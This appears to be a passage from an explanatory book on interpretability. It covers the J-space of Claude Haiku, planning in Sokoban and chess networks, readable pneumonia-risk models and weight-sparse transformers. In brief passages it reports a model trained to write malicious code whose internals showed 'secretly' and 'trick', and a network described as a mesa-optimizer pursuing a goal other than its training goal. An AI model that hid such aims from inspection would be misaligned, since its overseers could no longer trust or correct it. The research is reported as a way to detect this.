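Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns that the lens detects the J-space. They found that the model could also produce these patterns when told to and use them in several tasks. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Most of the model's activity lies outside the J-space. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning. The lens gave mostly noise in the first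 third of the layers, and in the last few it mainly showed the next word.

They also tested whether reportable patterns affect behaviour by training a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations when no one interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new patterns from the J-space largely reversed the improvement.

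This may explain Haiku's mistake. If its table entries and size estimates lie outside the J-space, the model can use them but cannot put them into words, so it gives a textbook explanation instead. The evidence is indirect, since the addition study used an older model and a different method. The basic lens also detects only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it could easily miss "a sum near 92" even if the model could report it.

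### Criticism of the workspace comparison

Gurnee and colleagues named their finding after global workspace theory, which holds that a person becomes conscious of a small amount of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They acknowledge that the comparison is incomplete. The theory relies on loops that send signals back to earlier stages in the brain and on sharp competition for entry to the workspace. A language model processes each word in a single pass and has no clearly separate input processors. It shows some competition, but this may not be of the same kind.

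Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a response by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. They write that they exchanged several rounds of questions with the Anthropic team before publication, and that the team's report changed partly as a result. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face article that reproduces a small example on an open model, rejects both the conclusion that Claude has subjective experiences and the conclusion that it has none. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience.

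A more pressing problem for inspection is that the lens produces words rather than statements that could be true or false. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". These are useful warnings, but the same words might appear if a model inferred that a user was trying to trick it. A reader has to use the context, or an intervention, to work out how the model is using them.

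### Inspecting the addition circuit

The main parts of the addition circuit pass the readability test, at least within the 10,000 problems. A person can look at a feature's plot and say that it responds to a 6 and a 9. Making the features readable took a second network and a lot of manual labelling, which is why some researchers train networks to be readable from the start. The labels are less reliable outside arithmetic, as the journal references show.

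Item checking gives a mixed result. Anyone can confirm that 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5 without knowing anything else about Haiku. But to judge whether the other path is mistaken when it estimates 95 as "near 92", a person has to know how the model combines the estimate with the last digit. Under the simplified rule for the last step, an error of 3 does no harm, while an error of 6 gives the wrong answer.

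The circuit is a better guide to Haiku's behaviour than Haiku's own explanation, but still not a good one. Someone who believed the explanation would expect the estimate of the sum to change when the last-digit path failed, but it mostly didn't. Someone who knew the circuit could predict that the estimate would mostly stay the same, and might also predict 98 in the first experiment, but would wrongly expect 92 in the second. For ordinary two-digit sums, running all 10,000 and checking the answers would be easier than predicting them from the circuit. Understanding the circuit would be more useful for cases that nobody can list in advance, such as dates in references and times in tables, but a person would also need to predict when Haiku will add.

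## Sokoban and chess networks: planning knowledge in the weights

The study of Haiku's arithmetic left open how the model recognises when to add, which is a question about control knowledge. Sokoban is a good game for studying such knowledge because it requires little else. A player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. The rules are simple, and the difficulty is in deciding which box to push first, by which route, and when to give up on a route. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

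### A network with no search procedure

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a neural network to play Sokoban without giving it a search procedure or any description of what a move does. The network received the board as input, chose which of four directions to move the box-pushing figure, and got a reward for putting boxes on targets and a larger one for finishing the puzzle. After a billion moves of training, it solved 99% of new puzzles from the same source. Another network, which had a built-in procedure for simulating future moves, solved 84%.

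The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each pass is called a "tick". The network's internal activity is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per layer for every square. A channel is one of these 32 numbers taken across the whole board, so it works like a map.

On the hardest set of puzzles, a deeper version of the network solved 80% in under 48 minutes. A conventional tree search, with a smaller network suggesting moves, solved 94% but took ten hours.

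Guez and colleagues judged planning by whether the network could handle unfamiliar puzzles, learn from fairly few examples and make good use of extra time. The network did all three, but a large collection of habits might produce the same behaviour without anything inside the network that a person would recognise as a plan.

### Reading a planned move

A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a network's activity to find out what information that activity contains. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same design and used probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never.

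For each answer, the probe multiplies the activity at the square by a set of weights and adds up the results. Suppose a square has two numbers instead of 32, and both are 1:

- The weights for "right" are 2 and 1, so "right" scores 2 + 1 = 3.
- The weights for "down" are −1 and 2, so "down" scores −1 + 2 = 1.

"Right" has the higher score, so the probe reads a planned push to the right.

The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games, using what the agent later did as the correct answers, and tested them on 1,000 others. A probe might compute the answers itself instead of reading them from the network, so the researchers also trained probes on the board alone, and these did far worse. Probes given the neighbouring squares as well did hardly any better than probes given one square, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

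The readings, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In one puzzle, the network at first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This was the shortest route, but the box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching the side it needed to push from next. Over the following ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked. PLANNER's goals were explicit in the program, but researchers studying this network had to guess what form a plan might take before they could look for one.

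### Changing the plan

A probe can also find information that a network contains but doesn't use. To test for this, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for a chosen direction to the activity at a square and watched what the agent did. In the example, adding the weights for "down", −1 and 2, changes the activity from 1 and 1 to 0 and 3. "Right" still scores 3, but "down" now scores 6. If the network plans with this pattern, the agent should push the box down.

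The researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent take the long one. They added the trained probes' weights for "never" at squares on the short route, and the weights for a direction at the start of the long route. There were 200 puzzles for the agent's route and 200 for a box's route, each set made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that the agent solved by the long route. For comparison, the researchers repeated this with weights from untrained probes.

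| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results for untrained probes varied widely from one probe to another, but the trained probes did much better on average in every layer.

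These puzzles were simple and made for the purpose. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried a similar method on standard hard puzzles, changing single steps in about 24,000 cases. Their probe for box directions could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance, but changing the representation it read altered the agent's action as intended only 49.3% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they left out pushes that would obviously trap the box and counted a case as a success if any of the three other directions worked.

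The probe for the agent's own direction was fairly accurate, with an F1 score (which penalises both false alarms and misses) of 72.3 out of 100, against 86.4 for boxes. But changing what it read worked much less often than it did for boxes, only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% on the more generous count. So a probe's reading can be easy to understand and usually correct even when what it reads has little influence on what the system does.

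### Extending and pruning a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the network by hand instead of using probes, and found that many were maps of the plan. One channel, for example, is active at squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. They labelled 59 of the 96 as path channels. Changing the box channels directly altered the agent's next action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the best result with a probe. For channels representing the agent's own movements, the figure was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% with a probe. The researchers concluded that the probes had also given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan.

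Because the channels were readable, the researchers could examine the weights connecting them and work out how the network builds a route:

1. **Start.** Some weights respond to boxes and targets, and activate path channels on the squares beside them.
2. **Extend.** If the channel for pushing right is active at one square, other weights activate it at the next square to the right. A second set works backwards from the target.
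3. **Turn.** Weaker connections pass activity to the channel for a different direction, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.
4. **Prune.** Walls produce negative activity. The connections that extend a route also carry this negative activity back along it, which weakens the route and lets another one take over.
5. **Choose.** Where two routes for a box compete, each suppresses the other, and the one that is slightly stronger wins.

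Only the channels for the near future compete with each other. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the second push in a long-term channel until the first is done.

The weights in the second step amount to a rule that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. The network uses the same weights at every square, so a person can check this rule once for the whole board. The third step is harder to judge, because whether a preference for straight routes is good depends on how the network prunes bad routes and on what the puzzles are like.

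The researchers tested the account of pruning on a puzzle in which the network extended a route around a bend and into a wall. When they changed the activity next to the wall from negative to positive, the network planned to push the box straight through the wall. They repeated the change at similar points in 512 puzzles. This stopped the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative activity also has other uses. Four more networks, trained separately, had the same kinds of channels and connections.

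### Extra time

A route grows only a few squares per tick, so a long one may be unfinished when the agent has to move. Guez and colleagues had found that up to ten extra steps of computation at the start raised the success rate on medium puzzles by about 5%. In the 2024 study, six extra steps raised it by 4.7%, and it declined slightly beyond 16. Extra time helps by keeping the agent from acting too soon. On puzzles that the network could solve only with the six extra steps, the agent without them pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early.

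The network had also learned to use extra moves as time to plan. Every move carries a small penalty, but the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began in the first five moves. The plan improved faster during the cycles than at other times, and making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When they trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, those networks replaced some of the walking with waiting.

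In effect, the network has learned to delay by pacing while its plan is incomplete, though someone who only watched the agent would probably take the pacing for a mistake. The designers of NEOMYCIN had to write down this kind of control knowledge themselves. The researchers who studied the network inferred the knowledge from experiments and did not find a part of the network that represents it.

### How much the account explains

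Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much the network depends on its path channels by erasing what they had carried over from earlier moves. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium puzzles by 57.6%. Doing it to the other 37 channels cut the rate by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. So the path channels hold most of the long-term plan. These percentages measure the network's reliance on the channels, and the share of its behaviour that a person could explain may be much smaller. The researchers found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels.

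They also found that the network tends to take whichever route connects a box to a target first, with no direct preference for short routes. The first to connect is normally the shorter one, and each move carries a penalty, so a reader of the plan could wrongly assume that the network compares the lengths of routes. To show that it does not, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer one three squares short instead, it chose the shorter.

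They argue that this makes the network a real example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that uses internal reasoning to pursue its own goal. The network's goal differs from the one it was trained on, though the difference is harmless here. Inspection can still miss why the network follows a sensible policy, because the reason may not be recorded in any single part of it. The same was true of MYCIN when it avoided asking whether a child was an alcoholic.

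The account helped the researchers repair a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where activity faded before a long route was complete. After they multiplied the weights that maintain and extend routes by 1.2, the network could solve zigzag puzzles up to 25 squares wide, up from 15. Larger multipliers could make the activity chaotic, and the network then got stuck on bad routes.

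The researchers don't know how the agent decides when to switch between boxes. It may push one box part of the way, work on another, and return to the first to save steps. Moving the agent or changing an obstacle slightly can also change the plan for no apparent reason.

PRODIGY's learned rules could be read, timed and discarded one at a time without breaking the program. Nobody has extracted a comparable set of rules from the Sokoban network. The closest result in these studies is from 2024, when Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the last stage of the network, which had about 800,000 weights, with a simple formula that had 135 weights. The formula chose the same move as the original 77.9% of the time on medium puzzles, but it still needed the rest of the network to do the planning.

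### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a harder test, because a good move may depend on many pieces and on an opponent's replies. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a conventional search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. It scores the possible moves in a single pass over the position, yet it reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

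In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A player who doesn't see the rook move has no reason to give up the knight. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, the square h4 should affect its decision, even though the rook doesn't get there until the third move.

The researchers tested this by running the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different best move, then copying the activity at one square from the altered position into the original. If the network's answer got much worse, that square held information the network needed. Copying the activity at the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying it at the most important other square, excluding the first move's destination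 and the altered square, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Setting the number for this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

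This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions, but Jenner and colleagues chose positions where it was likely to. They started with 900,000 puzzles, removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, and kept 22,500. That was a sensible way to test whether look-ahead exists, but it doesn't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary games. They also studied only one line of play in each puzzle, and did not work out the steps of Leela's method as Taufeeque and colleagues did for Sokoban.

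*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How it looks ahead depends heavily on the position, so findings from one puzzle may not apply to another.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines cases that Jenner and colleagues had filtered out. It applies their tests to "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead fails or works normally and is then overridden. It concludes that learned priors, the network's general tendencies to favour some moves over others, override the look-ahead. If so, someone could find the winning line inside the network, check that it is correct, and still predict the wrong move. Predicting behaviour would require knowing how the network resolves conflicts between look-ahead and priors.

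### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Another way to test whether people can understand knowledge from a network is to teach it to them. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Each grandmaster first tried to find AlphaZero's plan in a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's calculations, and later took another test.

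One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5 to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, planning to retreat to e3 afterwards. This puts the bishop on the same square but leaves Black's pawn on h6, where it is a weakness. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster agreed that this was clever and explained that the h6 pawn would help White attack with pawns.

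This grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles on the concept before the training and in two of four afterwards. That is an encouraging but small change in a small test. A player who learned nothing and had a constant 25% chance of finding each plan would score zero the first time and at least two the second about 8% of the time. With several players and concepts, one such result could easily be luck, and Schut and colleagues presented this one as an example of successful teaching.

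Even a larger improvement would be hard to interpret without a comparison group, because the grandmaster might have learned the concept or might just have got used to the kinds of moves AlphaZero plays. To tell which, researchers could have similar players spend the same time on AlphaZero's calculations for unrelated positions, then give everyone the same final test. They would also need to check that the later puzzles were no easier than the earlier ones.

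The grandmaster's explanation of the bishop move passes the tests of readability and item checking, since another strong player can understand it and look for a refutation. But it covers only one position. To turn the concept into moves as good as AlphaZero's, a player would also need to know when provoking a pawn is worthwhile in other positions and when another plan should take priority.

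## Pneumonia models and sparse transformers: measuring the cost of readability

Haiku's addition circuit and the Sokoban network's path channels were hard to find partly because neither network was trained to be readable. Researchers can instead restrict a model before training so that what it learns is easier to read. Two groups measured how much competence models lose under such restrictions, one with models that predict deaths from pneumonia and the other with small language models.

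### The network that nobody used on patients

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried using machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those patients to hospital and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and often safer for people at low risk. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), neural networks were the most accurate models, but the project's researchers considered them too risky to use on patients.

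A different model had alarmed them. It learned readable if-then rules, one of which was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Suppose that 20% of patients with asthma would die without this care and 5% die with it, compared with 11% of other patients. For patients with asthma, the records contain only the 5% rate, so a model trained on them predicts that asthma lowers the risk of death. A doctor who relied on the model might send home the patients who most needed intensive care.

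*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. All of them were inpatients, so the records couldn't show how anyone would have fared if treated at home, which was what a doctor needed to know.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have repaired it, for example by removing asthma from the input, but they knew about it only because the rules were readable, and they had no good way to find out what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which gives each feature of a patient a single weight. The regression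 model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could correct that by changing one number.

The usual measure of the predictive performance lost through this choice is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Caruana and colleagues report that a neural network scored 0.86 on one dataset and logistic regression 0.77, so the network ranked about nine more pairs in every hundred correctly. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, its advantage was only about 0.02.

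Using a different measure on that dataset, Cooper and colleagues found even smaller differences between the models. They had each model pick out the patients most likely to survive and counted how many of those died. The error rates of all eight methods were within one percentage point of one another. That gap can still matter because the rates themselves were low, all below 1.5% when the models picked out about 30% of patients. A model with an error rate of 1.4% would wrongly label as safe almost three times as many dying patients as a model with a rate of 0.5%.

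### A model made of graphs

Logistic regression is readable but rigid. If it treats age as a number, each extra year must change the risk score by the same amount, whether the patient is 30 or 80. A generalized additive model replaces the single weight with a curve, which can be flat up to 50 and then rise. Caruana and colleagues used a version that also includes some pairs of features:

**log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)**

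The log odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. β₀ is a baseline for all patients, each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ depends on two features together. A person can view each curve as a graph and each pair as a heat map. The training program fits the curves first, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how much each improves the fit. It kept ten pairs, so the model has 56 terms, including the curves for the 46 features.

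To get a prediction, a person reads a number off each graph and adds them up. A death rate of about 10% corresponds to a baseline of −2.2. If the other terms are zero:

- Being 86 adds 0.35, which gives −1.85, or a 14% risk of death.
- If that patient also has a temperature above 41.5°C, this adds about 1, which gives −0.85, or a 30% risk.
- Being under 50 subtracts 0.27 from the baseline, which gives −2.47, or an 8% risk.

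The pairs capture combinations that separate curves would miss. For example, risk generally rises with age, but the term for age and cancer is highest for the youngest cancer patients. Caruana and colleagues think this reflects the difference between childhood and adult cancers.

### Correcting the asthma graph

The additive model learned the asthma pattern too. A clinician can see in the asthma graph that the value for "yes" is below zero, which means lower risk. They can set the graph to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the prediction, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't shift the predictions up or down overall.

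The clinician has to know how hospitals treat asthma to recognize that the graph needs correcting. The graph doesn't include a reason, just as MYCIN's rule about tetracycline didn't mention teeth. The records also can't show how high to redraw the graph, so the clinician must rely on other evidence or their own judgement.

Setting the asthma graph to zero may also be an incomplete correction, because another term in the model depends on how many of ten diseases a patient has, and asthma is one of them. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. They warn that if someone removes a feature and retrains the model, the graphs for related features may change. So a person can easily read and edit one graph, but has to look at others to judge the effect of the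 edit.

Some graphs show problems in the data. The heart rate graph has an odd shape because the records contain no values between 40 and 120. Patients in that range apparently counted as normal and got a zero, the same code used for patients whose heart rate wasn't measured.

### What the graphs cost in accuracy

Caruana and colleagues reported these AUC values for predicting pneumonia deaths and for a larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost are hard to read because they each combine many decision trees.

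| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs did best on pneumonia and about as well as LogitBoost on readmission. The table has no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. It also doesn't include a neural network. If the project's network beat logistic regression by about 0.02, it would have scored roughly 0.863, slightly more than the additive model. On the pneumonia data, then, using a readable model reduced accuracy very little, if at all.

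Logistic regression may have done worse because medical experts had divided its continuous measurements into ranges, such as ages 64 to 68 and 69 to 72, rather than because it was a simpler model. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, most of the difference between the two models. The ranges were readable and clinically meaningful, but using them lost useful information.

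The AUC is also an imperfect measure of competence here. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so those with asthma had received the same intensive care. A model with a corrected asthma graph would probably score slightly lower on the test, even though it would be safer to use.

The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much each contributes to a particular patient's risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top term was a total of 40 inpatient visits. This is a good way to check one prediction, but a misleading term that affects only a few patients could go unnoticed for a long time.

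### Is there usually a trade-off?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, and argued that people often give up readability without gaining accuracy. Her argument is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or blood pressure. She wrote that once such data is carefully prepared, complex models often predict no better than simple ones.

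One of her examples is a set of rules that a program learned from criminal records in Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if they are 21 to 23 and have two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if they have more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, and if clerks enter 1% of these incorrectly, about 73% of forms will contain a mistake. A defendant can also see that the rules predict an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no previous offences, and can challenge that.

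But COMPAS is weak evidence about complex models, because experts designed it by hand and, as Rudin notes, it would probably be readable if the company published it. A 2018 competition to predict who would default on credit is better evidence. Entrants had to build an unreadable model and then explain it, but Rudin reports that readable models did just as well on the same data, and that one of them won a prize.

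She also found that readability can improve accuracy. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed set of data differed by at most 1%. Her team gained more by reading the results to find and correct errors in the data. Reading results this way can uncover errors like the gap in the heart rate records.

Rudin explains why accurate readable models might be common by considering all the models that predict nearly as well as the best one, which she calls the Rashomon set. With limited data, this set may be large and varied, since very different models can fit the same cases about equally well. The larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. She does not claim that an accurate simple model always exists.

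Finding the simple model can still be hard. The program that learned the arrest rules minimises:

**share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules**

If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. There are far too many possible rule lists to try them all, so the program needs mathematical shortcuts. Rudin acknowledges that readable models can take a lot of computing and expert time to build, but thinks a serious mistake in a court or a hospital is worse.

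In the project's other pneumonia study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a specially trained neural network was the best of 11 models at predicting deaths and severe complications, even though the data were structured. The paper concludes that small gains in accuracy are valuable when a disease is common. The United States has about 4.1 million pneumonia patients a year, so better decisions for just 0.1% of them would affect 4,100 people. This is a good reason to measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model instead of assuming that none is. The study doesn't show that the loss was large, because the 11 models did not include the later kind of additive model.

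Someone also has to create the meaningful columns. In the 1997 pneumonia study, clinical experts chose 46 features from more than 250. Photographs and text don't come with columns like these. For images, Rudin proposes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, and she reports that such networks are about as accurate as ordinary ones. A person can see which two heads or wings the network has matched. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, and the matched parts don't show how it does that.

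### Training a language model with few connections

Language models have to learn their own features from text. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make those features readable by limiting the connections between them. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each unit connects to many others. In the sparsest models the team trained, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

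After each training step, their program kept the weights furthest from zero in each table and set the rest to zero. If it could keep two of the weights 0.9, −0.05, −0.4 and 0.02, they would become 0.9, 0, −0.4 and 0. The program kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number allowed. A unit with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other units, so the concept is more likely to end up in one place.

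To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could give the right answer a probability of about 86% with every other unit frozen at its average activity. The researchers then counted the connections in each circuit and averaged the counts over the tasks.

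### Closing quotes and counting brackets

In Python, a string of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes, the points where units read, process or write information, and nine connections. It works in three steps:

1. One unit becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
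2. When the string has to end, an attention head uses the activity of the "either kind" unit to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the other unit's value from there. A positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit, and did badly when they froze only the circuit. A Python programmer can check every step of the circuit. But its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so they may also be involved in other tasks. The researchers found that some nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data and others did not.

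A second circuit allowed them to predict mistakes. The model must track how many lists are open to decide whether to close one or two. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. If two brackets each count as 1, the average is 0.2 over ten words and symbols but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. They also caused mistakes by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability made mistakes on long lists too.

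This result is more useful for predicting behaviour than the one from the addition circuit. Someone who understood the average could predict a kind of failure in both the isolated circuit and the whole model. But the researchers chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day on each. The units in the bracket circuit also had 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubted that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task.

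Even the smallest circuits leave something out. Freezing a unit at its average is a fairly lenient test, because a circuit that passes might fail if the other units varied as they normally do. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, in which researchers replace supposedly irrelevant activity with activity from other texts.

### The capability–interpretability curve

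When a sparse and a dense model predicted Python equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse.

Gao and colleagues found that increasing a model's total size while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shifted the whole curve, improving both the predictions and the circuits. Suppose a model has 100,000 nonzero weights and 1,000 units, an average of 100 per unit. A larger model that spreads the same number of weights over 4,000 units has an average of only 25 per unit. It also has more ways to arrange its connections, so training can find more useful ones.

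Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the difference comes from training methods that could improve, and part comes from the hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. On one common processor, the circuits that handle solid blocks can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip.

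The researchers do not expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they said they aimed to reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They also tested the models on simple patterns in code, so the curve may look different for harder abilities.

Using a sparse model to study a dense one may be a way to gain readability without losing competence. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate its activity into that of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on the end of a line of code had a weaker effect. They suggest training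 such a sparse model only on a narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception.

A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of whole circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have a meaning that a person can state, far more than in dense models. That would allow item checking at the smallest scale. However, the paper notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a person who understands it in one circuit may still have to check the others.

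### Equal data and equal readability

The pneumonia comparison keeps the data fixed and measures the difference in AUC between kinds of model. For the additive model, that difference was close to zero on the 14,199 patients. The OpenAI comparison can also keep readability fixed, by choosing models with circuits of the same size, and measure how well each predicts code. A larger model does better, so extra computing can make up for part of the capability lost to readability. An organisation that could pay for 1,000 times the computing might lose no capability on a small problem, while one with a fixed budget would have to accept a much weaker model.

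The pneumonia models also had an easier problem, because experts had already supplied features such as age and temperature, while the sparse models had to learn even basic features such as quotation marks. Nobody in these studies trained both kinds of model on the same task, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in lost performance comes from language and how much from the method.

The studies also measure readability differently. Caruana and colleagues describe models with 56 terms and with more than 4,000 as intelligible, without testing how well clinicians understood either. Gao and colleagues count connections, but regard the count as only a proxy for what a person can understand. A more direct test would be to plant errors like the asthma pattern in the training data of several models, then record how many errors people found and how long they took.

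## Language-model agents: written procedures and written reasoning

Sparse models take a lot of resources to train because training has to make the weights themselves readable. In 2025 and 2026, most designers of AI agents (language models that work through a task in several steps, using tools such as a file system or a web browser) chose a method that takes fewer resources. They left the weights as they were and put the procedures for particular jobs in ordinary text, which the model reads when it needs them. The model also writes out its reasoning as it works. A person can change what such an agent does by editing a document, which is close to McCarthy's hope for a machine that people could improve by telling it things. But the model's ability to follow the document is still in its weights.

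### A skill for PDF files

Anthropic calls its written procedures skills. A skill is a folder with a main file, SKILL.md, and sometimes other documents and programs. The example in Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, its documentation for developers, is a skill for handling PDF documents. This is an abridged version of the main file:

```
name: pdf-processing
description: Extract text and tables from PDF files, fill forms.
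   Use when the user mentions PDFs.

Use pdfplumber to extract text:
   with pdfplumber.open("document.pdf") as pdf:
      text = pdf.pages[0].extract_text()

For filling in forms, see FORMS.md.
```

Claude, Anthropic's model, reads a skill in stages:

1. At startup, it receives only the name and description of each installed skill, which take up about 100 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
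2. If a request seems to match the description, it reads the rest of SKILL.md, normally less than 5,000 tokens.
3. It opens FORMS.md only if it has to fill in a form. It can also run any programs in the folder without reading their code.

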